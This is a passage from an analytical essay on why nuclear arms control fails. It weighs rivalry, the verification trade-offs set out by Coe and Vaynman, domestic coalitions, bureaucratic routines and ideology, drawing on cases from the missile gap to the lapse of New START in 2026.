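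Each government blamed another. *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Russia's envoy in Geneva, who blamed Washington's readiness to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", apparently meaning the stored warheads that the United States could put back on missiles. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026; roughly, how the American "better" became the enemy of the good) reported in August that Russia and the United States had no dialogue. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) quotes the Kremlin's spokesman, who said in September that talks should have begun "yesterday".

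China's build-up makes a treaty with Russia alone less attractive to Washington. The US Defense Department estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024, and expected it to have over 1,000 by 2030. China has also built about 300 new missile silos. How much this matters to the United States depends on its doctrine. Assured destruction requires enough surviving warheads to devastate both China and Russia, which the United States has long had. Aiming two warheads at every new silo would require about 600 more, almost two fifths of the New START limit.

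China's nuclear expansion may be a response to American weapons. Lewis-Jones cites research on Chinese strategists' worries that American non-nuclear weapons could threaten China's nuclear forces. If only a tenth of its warheads survived an attack, a country with 200 would have 20 left, most of which a modest missile defence might stop, while a country with 1,000 would have 100 left. But a larger arsenal would also help China deter the United States from defending Taiwan, and Beijing has said too little about its aims for outsiders to separate the two motives.

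American missile defence plans make the problem worse. In January 2025 Trump ordered a shield, later named Golden Dome, against missiles from any country. Earlier administrations had designed defences of American territory mainly against small attacks and relied on retaliation to deter Russia and China. In the same order, Trump promised to guarantee the United States' ability to retaliate. Russia and China objected to the project in a joint statement that May. If the shield worked, it would weaken their ability to retaliate, so they have reason to build more missiles well before anyone knows whether it will work.

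On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that nobody can win a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the declaration did not mention negotiations on a three-way treaty, which China has consistently rejected because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. The Arms Control Association points out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, went further in 2022 by also endorsing the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The three leaders can evidently acknowledge the common danger without any of them accepting a limit. In early December the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear tests,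 but Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the nuclear powers still had not joined.

In 2024, Ireland and New Zealand proposed a UN panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, the first such UN study since the 1980s according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In the final vote that December, 136 countries were in favour, 3 were against and 29 abstained, according to the UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024). Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only China voted for the panel. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it, while India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan abstained. The United States, which had abstained in committee, did not vote.

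Britain said it voted against a UN panel on the effects of nuclear war because the consequences were already known, according to The Guardian's *UK says it voted against UN nuclear war panel because consequences already known*. That could make a study unnecessary, but it is hardly a reason to oppose one. France and Britain also reportedly pressed other NATO members to vote no, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. Deterrence depends on fear of those consequences, so one might expect a government that relies on it to welcome publicity for them. Their opposition makes more sense if the two governments were worried about support for nuclear weapons among their own citizens and allies, although neither said so.

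China voted for the panel while enlarging its arsenal faster than any other country, so the vote does not neatly separate states that put humanity first from those that put themselves first. Supporting research required no sacrifice from China. According to The Japan Times, Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki and became the panel's co-deputy chair, said he hoped to influence the nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". The panel is due to publish its findings in 2027.

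## Verification and the nature of the technology as an alternative explanation

Agreements to give up dangerous weapons may fail because neither side can check that the other has complied. If so, it matters less whether leaders speak of the nation or of humanity. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have made this argument most precisely.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, is incomplete. Arms races are expensive, and both sides would be better off negotiating the outcome that the race would produce anyway. Each government could prove its compliance by letting in enough inspectors. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, they would catch a violation at once and neither side would need to trust the other. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why governments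 refuse to let them in.

One argument is that inspectors learn too much. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles may also find out how to attack it. Inspection must therefore be thorough enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

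### A numerical example

Suppose everything in dispute between countries A and B is worth 100 points. An arms race would waste 40 of them and leave each country with 30. If B promises not to arm, they save the 40 and take 50 each. But if B arms secretly and succeeds, it can extract 90. If A catches B, the race resumes and B gets 30.

Without inspectors, A has a 20 per cent chance of catching B. Cheating is worth 90 to B if undetected and 30 if caught, so its expected value is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78. B gets only 50 by complying, so B cheats. The chance of detection has to reach two thirds before cheating is worth no more than complying. Inspectors can raise it that far, but what they learn also increases what A could gain by breaking the agreement.

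| | No inspectors | Inspectors learn little else | Inspectors learn a lot else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that A catches B | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Value to B of cheating | 78 | 48 | 48 |
| Value to A of breaking the agreement | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Result if each gets 50 by complying | B cheats | Both comply | A breaks the agreement |

Dividing the points differently would not make the agreement in the last column work, because B needs at least 48 points and A at least 60, and there are only 100 to divide. Lighter inspection doesn't help either if A's gain rises steadily with detection, because each ten percentage points of detection that A gives up reduces what A needs by 6 points but raises what B needs by 6.

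If inspectors learned only whether B was cheating, even a very strong temptation to cheat would not prevent an agreement. A detection rate of about 71 per cent would be enough to deter B even if successful cheating would win it all 100 points.

Coe and Vaynman wrote about weapons in general, not dangers to the species, but their example can be extended to such dangers. Suppose the weapon is so dangerous that each country loses 10 points if anyone builds it. With revealing inspections that catch B 60 per cent of the time, cheating is worth 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 44 to B, and breaking the agreement is also worth 44 to A. Both now comply. How revealing an inspection leaders will tolerate therefore depends on how much they fear the weapon, so their view of the danger can still matter. This works only if breaking the agreement means building the weapon. If A could use the inspectors' reports to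 destroy B's programme in a surprise attack, fear of the weapon would not hold A back.

### Battleships and palaces

The great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London treaties of 1922 and 1930 without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could easily count them. The same powers discussed limits on aircraft and armies but agreed on none. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and any country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so only inspectors could have checked compliance. Britain opposed inspectors because they would have seen what the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how low its military stocks had fallen.

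Iraq had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, yet continued to obstruct international inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. To confirm that Iraq had no banned weapons, inspectors had to search the palaces where he lived and question the security office that guarded him, because it had also hidden the weapons programmes. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had something to hide.

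Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off the United States could have satisfied itself about Iraq's weapons, and the 2003 war would not have happened. This assumes that the United States wanted to remove Saddam mainly because of the weapons. If it would have sought his overthrow anyway, perfect inspections might have removed the official reason for the war without preventing it.

American officials understood the trade-off early in the Cold War. The appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* quotes a 1951 CIA estimate that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal weapons but would expose more American secrets. The agency also assessed which country would gain more from the information inspectors picked up incidentally.

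The arms races in these three settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure does not show how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented.

### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) trace the difficulty to two properties of a technology. One is how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge this by how the technology looks, how it is made, where it is deployed, and how fast a civilian version could be converted to military use. The other is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors at a uranium plant learn little about a country's army, but inspectors at a drone factory may learn about many other weapons and commercial products.

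They apply the scheme to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, since the industrial revolution. Some changed type over time, so there are 29 cases in total.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2: space technology until 1970, long-range rockets since 1970 | Agreements on both |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16, including warships, aircraft and artillery | Many agreements, with limited inspections or none |
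| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6: nuclear technology, chemicals, biotechnology until 1953, long-range rockets until 1970, early firearms, hypersonic vehicles | Agreements on the first three |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5: biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970, cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles | One agreement, on biological weapons, without inspections |

Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as semiconductors, which are also widely used and hard to identify as military or civilian. No treaty limits these components, so including them would have made the theory look stronger, but governments had little reason to limit them.

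Ballistic missiles became easier to monitor between the early 1960s and the early 1970s. In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspectors at factories and launches. The Soviet Union refused inspections, and American officials privately doubted that the United States could accept them either. In 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a freeze on missile launchers without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making this possible. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities by 1962, but that military and space rockets were hard to tell apart because they shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the military rockets were in remote silos and easy to recognize. But the balance of forces had changed too.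 A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union well behind, so relative gains could explain its refusal equally well.

The American consultants recognized in 1946 that the same plant can make nuclear material for power stations or for bombs. Satellites cannot show which it is making, but inspectors can find out while learning little else. This helps explain why countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors for industrial espionage, but they mentioned no wider military risk.

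However, uranium was no easier to inspect in 1968 than in 1946, when Moscow refused foreign inspectors. The more obvious difference is that the 1968 treaty let the superpowers keep their bombs. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Coe and Vaynman offer the partial answer that a ban requires closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons because, as Schelling noted, hidden bombs matter more under a ban. That helps explain why the superpowers could later accept ceilings on their own forces, but not why other countries accepted a ban.

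**Biological agents** fit the scheme less well. The same equipment can produce germs for a vaccine or for a weapon. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 avoided the problem by banning only the use of such weapons in war, which is much easier to observe than their production. Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology after 1953 in the worst group because it has so many civilian uses. Yet they put chemicals in a better group despite giving them the same scores, with few military uses and many civilian ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does allow intrusive inspections. They explain that the chemical industry was already used to heavy regulation and had few valuable secrets left, while biotechnology companies had many. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on the industries' interests as well as the two properties, and the difference would have been hard to predict from the scores.

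The scheme works best for space weapons. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence thought it would be extremely difficult to hide a bomb in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons there without providing for inspections in orbit. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle, which Washington regarded as civilian. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections would reveal too much. The administration was also developing missile defences that might have put weapons in space, which gave it a reason to avoid even a verifiable ban.

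### Part of distrust or a rival to it

Inspection is dangerous mainly between countries that might fight. Norway would lose little if Danish inspectors toured its bases. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement fails because one country cannot credibly promise not to exploit what its inspectors learn about the other. This closely resembles the security dilemma, with information in place of weapons. Britain's fear of inspectors between the wars fits this pattern too, even though it worried about France, a friend. If France had learned how weak Britain was, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

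The verification account therefore depends on rivalry rather than being an alternative to it. It explains why the same rivalry blocks some agreements and not others. It also implies that rivals can agree without trusting each other more, if somebody finds a way to inspect that reveals less.

Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives beliefs about the rival a larger role. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that a government will not sign one if it is sure its rival would cheat. If political upheaval in the rival country makes the government less sure, it may risk an agreement, but only with intrusive monitoring. On her account, American and Soviet uncertainty about each other probably helped produce the INF treaty of 1987. This qualifies the earlier claim that a rival's intentions do not matter if there is enough monitoring, since they may still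 determine whether a government looks for an acceptable form of inspection at all. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, likewise thinks scholars should ask why adversaries negotiate before asking how they could verify a treaty.

Others doubt that verification is the main obstacle. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute, dismisses the idea that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. It also criticises Washington's reluctance to act on violations for fear of damaging the arms control process. That reluctance is a problem for the model, which assumes that a country caught cheating loses the benefits of the agreement. If A in the example catches B 90 per cent of the time but responds to only half the violations it catches, B faces a 45 per cent chance of punishment, less than the two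 thirds needed to deter it.

### Telling the two accounts apart

If verification decides the outcome, the same two rivals should reach agreements on weapons they can monitor while failing to agree on others, whereas general distrust would affect both. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a second agreement on missiles, in June 1979, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. The naval treaties show the same pattern. This pattern is the best evidence that the technology has an independent effect.

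The verification explanation also implies that agreement should become possible when monitoring improves, even if the rivals remain as hostile as before. Both monitoring and the balance of forces changed between the missile talks of 1964 and 1972, so comparing them can't show whether better monitoring made agreement possible.

If distrust is the main obstacle to arms control, agreements should collapse when relations worsen, even if the weapons are easy to count. The end of New START in February 2026 supports this. Missile silos were no harder to see than when the treaty was signed, and the United States and Russia had years of experience with its inspections. Difficulties with verification therefore cannot explain why they let the treaty lapse without a replacement, but their worse relations and American concern about China's growing arsenal can.

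Coe and Vaynman note that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it expected Moscow to refuse and wanted the moral high ground. A historian who reads only the speeches could mistake such a proposal for a sincere attempt at restraint that failed over verification.

### What satellites changed

A satellite lets a government count its rival's silos without asking permission. The photographs also help the government target the silos, but the rival cannot prevent that by refusing a treaty. In the example, if A's chance of catching B from outside rose from 20 to 70 per cent, cheating would be worth only 48 to B and A would learn nothing extra by signing, so the agreement would hold without inspectors.

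Mobile missiles reduced this advantage. The missiles in the INF talks could move at night and evade satellites, so in the early 1980s Washington demanded inspections at any time and place. It backed down when officials considered what Soviet inspectors could see in the United States under the same rule. American engineers then designed a scanner for the gate of a Soviet missile factory. It could distinguish a banned missile from a similar permitted one by measuring the second stage through the closed canister.

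Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the risk of inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him because they had concluded that the army was mostly hiding its own failings. Coe and Vaynman treat this as a new estimate of how much inspections would endanger Soviet security. But Gorbachev was rethinking the whole rivalry in the same months, and a leader who thinks an attack is less likely has less reason to fear inspectors. The INF treaty is therefore consistent with both explanations, a new view of inspections and a new view of the rivalry.

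Independent monitoring also influenced what governments chose to limit. Earthquake sensors could not always distinguish underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, and the superpowers could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so the 1963 test ban left out underground tests. SALT I limited launchers rather than missiles because satellites could detect launchers more reliably. It did not restrict the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries added more.

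## Domestic politics, bureaucratic interests and ideology as alternative explanations

Distrust and the difficulty of inspection concern relations between countries, but a government could also neglect a danger to humanity for domestic reasons, even if it understood its rival perfectly. Politicians may need votes, the country's armed services and companies may need budgets, or leaders may have a doctrine to defend. Truman's choice of Baruch to satisfy Congress is a small example, and so is the armed forces' old interest in bigger bombs. The most useful episodes for testing these explanations are those in which they predict something that the security dilemma does not.

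### The missile gap

The political scientist Jack Snyder argued in *Myths of Empire* (1991) that great powers often exaggerate threats because coalitions at home gain from the exaggeration. Each group in the coalition wants something it could not get alone, such as a fleet or a tariff, so the groups support one another's projects and spread the cost over everyone else. They justify the projects by saying that the country is in danger, and after some years they may come to believe it.

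Suppose a society has five groups of equal size. Three of them each want a different weapons programme, which is worth 10 to the group that wants it and costs 15, split equally among all five groups. Each programme alone would lose by four votes to one. If the three groups vote for one another's programmes, each gains 10 and pays 9. The other two groups lose 9 each, and society loses 15 overall. The three winners have a strong incentive to tell the other two that an enemy is getting ahead.

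If Snyder is right, official fear should rise when budgets and elections are at stake, and persist despite evidence that the enemy is weak. If the security dilemma is the better explanation, fear should instead change with what a government learns about its rival.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence agencies soon thought that the Soviets might have 500 such missiles within a few years. Senator John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in 1958 and campaigned on it in 1960. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, but he would not publish them. By September 1961 the agencies also had satellite photographs, and they officially estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers, when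 the real number was about four.

Disagreements inside the US government over Soviet missile strength followed the services' budget interests quite closely. In June 1961 the national estimate was 50 to 100 Soviet ICBM launchers. Air force intelligence, whose service was buying the American ICBMs, gave a higher figure, and naval intelligence gave a far lower one. Fear of Moscow can't explain this difference, because both services feared Moscow and had much the same evidence.

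Some mistakes were not self-serving. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that April that a Soviet general had said of ICBMs, "we don't have a damn thing", according to William Burr in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994). American analysts had a respectable reason for leaving this out of the June estimate, since it came second-hand from somebody they knew nothing about, but the omission also kept the estimate high.

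The strongest evidence for Snyder's account is that the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles after McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that he could find no missile gap. According to the journalist David Halberstam, White House aides worked out that 450 missiles would be as effective as the 950 McNamara was then requesting. McNamara agreed, but said that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting "murdered". A cautious government might also have wanted a margin against later Soviet production, but McNamara reportedly cited Congress, and the security dilemma does not explain why he would.

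Snyder expected democracies to be better at correcting their strategic myths than countries run by cartels of generals and industrialists. American voters learned the truth within a year of the election, but by then the programme had its own supporters.

Burr also covers the Soviet side, using a once-classified Pentagon history of the arms race. According to that history, the Cuban missile crisis brought out existing dissatisfaction with Khrushchev's cheaper approach to missiles, and American pressure set off a two-year debate that ended in large orders for new ICBMs. The Soviet Union deployed roughly as many as its planners might have chosen to match American programmes. If so, an American exaggeration with largely domestic causes helped to produce a real Soviet force a few years later, and the security dilemma explains the Soviet response well. But some Soviet generals had been writing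 in a secret military journal that they needed more ICBMs, which Burr thinks could be read as pressure for a bigger budget.

### Multiple warheads

By the late 1960s American engineers could put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. These weapons, known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), made a first strike more tempting. In the earlier example, a force has 1,000 missile silos, and each warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying a silo. If both rivals have such a force and each missile carries one warhead, an attacker has to fire all its missiles and still leaves the victim with 300. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can aim two at every silo by firing 667 missiles, which leaves the victim with 90 and the attacker with 333 in reserve. Both countries are less safe in a crisis, regardless of which one had the idea first.

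In *Making the MIRV* (1975), Ted Greenwood found that the programme prospered because each organization saw its own use for it, so they did not have to agree on what the weapon was for. The navy wanted to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, the air force wanted to cover more targets, and McNamara could use the extra warheads to justify refusing requests for more missiles. Engineers liked the problem, and several groups had arrived at similar designs.

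In his 1973 article *Why We Buy the Weapons We Do*, James Kurth argued that when a major production line is about to run out of work, the government tends to give the company a new contract for something similar, because it wants to keep the factory and the jobs. Boeing's Minuteman led to Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, and Lockheed's Polaris led to the multiple-warhead Poseidon. If Kurth is right, one could use a manufacturer's order book to predict the date of its next weapon without knowing anything about the Soviet Union.

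Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) gives the general theory behind such accounts. Allison argued that a government's apparent choice is often the output of organizations following their procedures, or a compromise among officials who each see the problem from their own office. The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that a president appoints those officials and can overrule them. His objection matters for dangers to humanity because attributing a decision to procedures and compromise can leave no one responsible for it.

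Soviet missile defences were the main public reason the United States gave for putting multiple warheads on its missiles. The 1972 treaty limited those defences to almost nothing, but the United States continued to convert 550 Minuteman missiles and 31 submarines. The programme outlived its justification, as the bureaucratic explanation predicts. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of multiple warheads a few years earlier.

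However, rivalry played a large part in the failure to ban multiple warheads. In 1970 Washington proposed a ban on testing and deployment, with on-site inspections, after it had carried out many tests itself. Moscow proposed a ban on production and deployment that would have left it free to test and catch up. Each plan protected its sponsor's position, much as in 1946. Bureaucratic interests help to explain why multiple warheads were ready so early and had so much support in Washington, but they explain less well why two governments that were already negotiating could not stop them.

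Organizational factors within the Pentagon may also affect which rivals it prioritizes. Canter (2024), in *The Department of Defense, Offset Strategies, and the Prioritization of Great-Power Threats*, argues that the department turned its attention to Russia and China between 2014 and 2018 largely for organizational reasons, and that organizational trends have influenced the timing of similar shifts since the 1950s more than changes in the threat have. The 2014–2018 shift is hard to attribute mainly to organizational causes because Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and China was building military outposts in the South China Sea during the same period.

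### Why planners left out fire

Planners left fire out of their damage estimates for decades, although fire destroyed much of Hiroshima. Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004) traces this omission to the routines of the organizations that studied bomb damage. The wartime air force thought of bombing mainly as hitting particular buildings with high explosive, and it employed engineers who understood blast. Fire protection specialists also advised it, but most returned to civilian work after the war. The engineers who stayed received money to study blast, so they could soon predict it well enough to write handbooks. Few people studied fire, so planners considered it too unpredictable to include, and that judgement became a reason not to study it.

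Rivalry should have led the air force to count fire damage, because a government preparing to fight a dangerous enemy should want to know everything its weapons would do. Leaving out fire made each bomb look weaker, which could help justify buying more of them. Eden does not think anyone planned it that way, and routine better explains the habit, but the air force's interests gave it no reason to look for the mistake.

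In the 1980s physicists working for the Pentagon developed ways of predicting fire damage. Officials considered adopting them but shelved the idea in the early 1990s, as the Soviet Union was collapsing. That timing is hard to explain if fear of Moscow was what had kept fire damage out of war plans.

Eden's finding bears directly on threats to human survival, because nuclear winter requires fire. The organization with the most information about nuclear targets was poorly placed to discover this danger, and atmospheric scientists outside it raised the alarm in 1982 and 1983. The planners overlooked much of the danger to humanity because their methods hid it, not because they had weighed it against the danger from Moscow and chosen to ignore it.

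### Malenkov's retraction

On 12 March 1954 Georgy Malenkov, the Soviet prime minister, said in an election speech that a new world war fought with modern weapons would mean "the end of world civilization". TIME's *THE COLD WAR* reported that this claim was new to Russians, whose leaders had told them for years that such a war would destroy only the capitalist system. Another Soviet leader, Anastas Mikoyan, kept to the usual position in a speech the same day, saying that Soviet hydrogen bombs deterred aggressors.

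Four of the most senior physicists in the Soviet bomb programme, including its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, were drafting a similar warning for publication. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok, who describe the draft in the Cold War International History Project's bulletin, think Malenkov may have known its contents before he spoke. The physicists wrote that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make life impossible over the whole globe. That number was probably much too low, though few people were better qualified to guess. They called for a complete ban on the military use of atomic energy. They combined this appeal for humanity with an attack on the rival, accusing Eisenhower of misleading world opinion with his plan for sharing atomic materials.

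The minister in charge of the programme sent the draft to Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, on 1 April, with copies for Malenkov and the foreign minister, Molotov. The minister suggested printing it under other scientists' names because the real authors worked in secret. Somebody vetoed publication, presumably Khrushchev, Molotov or both. Later that month, after Khrushchev and Molotov had criticized him at a meeting of the party's Central Committee, Malenkov retracted his statement and said that the Soviet Union would crush an atomic aggressor with the same weapons. According to Smirnov and Zubok, he also predicted the collapse of capitalism, but TIME attributed that prediction to Khrushchev, who was speaking in the other chamber of the Soviet parliament.

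The party returned to the matter when it removed Malenkov as prime minister early the next year. According to the Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955), Molotov called the statement a "very dangerous theoretical error". Communists existed to overthrow capitalism, and a war that could destroy everyone might end history without their victory. Molotov complained that the confusion had spread to Palmiro Togliatti, the leader of the Italian communists, and that the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie had written "gibberish" about the destruction of humankind.

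This is good evidence that ideology mattered. The security dilemma can explain why a government would hide weakness, but not why it would care whether an Italian politician has the correct theory of history. Doctrine also made it possible to punish a prime minister for a statement the country's best physicists supported.

But Malenkov's accusers had other motives. Malenkov pointed out that they had seen the speech before he gave it. The Wilson Center's *[Uncorrected] Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group of the USSR* (1955) includes the decree against him, which also blames him for poor administration, failures in agriculture, favouring light industry and closeness to Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief whom the party had executed. His remark about civilization takes up two paragraphs of a long list. Soon after Malenkov's ousting, Khrushchev accepted much the same view of nuclear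 war. In 1956 the party dropped its doctrine that another world war was inevitable, and in 1958 Khrushchev personally approved articles by Sakharov on the dangers of nuclear tests.

Khrushchev also had a national security argument. He told the meeting in February 1955 that talk of the end of civilization "cannot mobilize but demobilize people", and that enemies abroad had seized on it. The decree added that such talk would help imperialists who hoped to frighten people with atomic blackmail. The American Joint Chiefs had worried about their own citizens in much the same way. Communist orthodoxy, political ambition and worry about the United States would each have been a reason to silence Malenkov, so any of them could explain his retraction.

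The argument had little visible effect on Soviet weapons development. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Hydrogen Bomb* counts three Soviet nuclear tests before Stalin's death in March 1953 and sixteen between that August and the end of 1955. Khrushchev also did not become consistently cautious after he adopted Malenkov's view. A leader who believes that nuclear war would be a catastrophe for everyone may still find the other side's fear of it useful. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Khrushchev's government reminded Britain and France that Soviet rockets could reach them, and he later took great risks over Berlin and Cuba.

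### States that expect to last forever

Molotov's doctrine belonged to one party, but the Russian scholars Yevgeny Uchaev and Artem Kvartalnov argue in *Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?* (2023) that every modern state rests on the assumption that history will continue indefinitely. They argue that this makes the end of humanity hard to take seriously. Medieval Christians expected history to end, and rulers used that expectation to justify universal empires. Modern states grew up with the idea that many countries would go on competing. Early modern England and France banned prophecies of the apocalypse. A state now asks its citizens to die for it if necessary, which makes sense only if the world will still be there afterwards.

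Nuclear weapons contradict this assumption, and Uchaev and Kvartalnov derive two predictions from that. People who grasp that humanity could end should want to limit national sovereignty. Where sovereign states survive, officials should reinterpret the weapons as compatible with an endless future, which the article calls "eternalizing" them. Officials might deny that a nuclear war would be so terrible, or trust in a perfect missile defence, as with Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. The article also finds a religious version in Vladimir Putin's 2018 remark that Russians killed in a nuclear war would go to paradise as martyrs.

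A first test gave some support to both predictions. The Russell–Einstein manifesto and the writer Jonathan Schell warned of extinction and called for limits on sovereignty. The campaign behind the treaty banning nuclear weapons puts more weight on humanitarian suffering and does not try to change the system of states. But campaigners chose their own words, and people who want a world government have a reason to stress extinction, so their politics could explain their warnings rather than result from them.

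In their 2024 article, Uchaev and Kvartalnov apply the argument to the negotiations on atomic energy in the 1940s and on climate change from 1987 to 1992. They conclude that policymakers in both cases were inclined to treat the threat as compatible with the existing world. The 1992 climate treaty fits this reading. Its stated aim was to keep greenhouse gases below a dangerous level while economic development continued, and it set no binding limits on emissions.

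This explanation does best against Sears's in the climate case, because an assumption about time can influence officials who have no rival in mind. It is less convincing in the atomic case. Acheson's committee and its consultants worked for a powerful state, yet they proposed taking uranium mines and dangerous plants out of national control, so at least some officials could absorb the idea. Fear of being cheated also explains the later talks without any theory of time.

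A belief that all modern states share cannot by itself explain why they agree on some dangers and not on others. In 1987, at the start of the climate case, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. They had the same sense of time then as when they discussed carbon dioxide, but replacing the gases in refrigerators and spray cans was much cheaper than replacing coal and oil. The historical link is also weaker than the theory requires, since Uchaev and Kvartalnov acknowledge that ancient Egypt, China and pre-Christian Rome had universal empires without expecting time to end.

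*The Anthropocene Consensus* (Uchaev, 2021), an earlier article by one of the pair, shows why they look to ideas. It argues that material interests cannot be the main obstacle, because every state has an obvious common interest in reducing a threat to everyone's existence. That conclusion does not follow from a common interest alone, since the players in a Stag Hunt also have one and can still fail to act on it.

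### Whether rivalry contains these causes

A defender of Sears could reply that these domestic interests get their arguments from rivalry. Kennedy could not have campaigned on a missile gap without a Soviet Union, and Khrushchev helped him by boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages. The end of the Cold War supports this reply. The air force had planned to buy 132 B-2 bombers, designed to attack the Soviet Union, but ended up with 21, although the manufacturer and its allies in Congress still wanted the contracts. Such interests had been able to add hundreds of missiles in 1961, when the Soviet Union was still a rival.

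Rivalry may therefore be necessary for large arms programmes without explaining their size, their timing or the errors behind them. These details can matter a great deal to a theory of why humanity goes unprotected, because deploying a thousand missiles instead of 450, or three warheads per missile instead of one, may change how a crisis ends.

The conditions in the abstract on *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* already include domestic actors and leaders' beliefs, so Sears could accept nearly everything Snyder, Greenwood, and Smirnov and Zubok describe. But without a rule for weighing the conditions, his theory could be made to fit any outcome. Suppose a historian scores ten episodes on three conditions that are unrelated to the outcome, so that each points the right way half the time by chance. If an episode fits when at least one condition points the right way, seven in eight episodes will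 fit by luck, and all ten will fit about 26 per cent of the time. If at least two conditions must point the right way, each episode has an even chance of fitting, and the chance that all ten fit is about one in a thousand. Only the second rule puts the theory at much risk of failing, even though the conditions are the same.

Sears's claim that rivalry is the central dynamic is easier to refute than his full list of conditions. The claim holds only if domestic groups and leaders' beliefs matter mainly because they make people fear the rival more than the common danger. A credible warning that failed while nobody in the records was thinking about a rival would count against it. Species loss and climate change are the most likely examples. Eden's planners are harder to use as a counterexample because for many years they had no credible warning to reject, so their mistake falls outside Sears's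 definition of failure. That exclusion is legitimate, but it means the theory does not cover organizations that prevent a warning from arising.

Malenkov's case shows how difficult the test can be even with good records. Sears could classify it under domestic actors, leaders' beliefs or fear of the United States. To decide among them, a historian would need to know what Khrushchev would have said if Malenkov had not been his rival. The explanations are easier to separate where one circumstance changed and the others stayed roughly the same.

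| What happens | Security dilemma | Domestic coalitions | Bureaucratic interests and routines | Ideology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival turns out to be weaker than feared | The programme shrinks | It continues while its supporters hold together | It continues until the orders run out | It continues if doctrine requires it |
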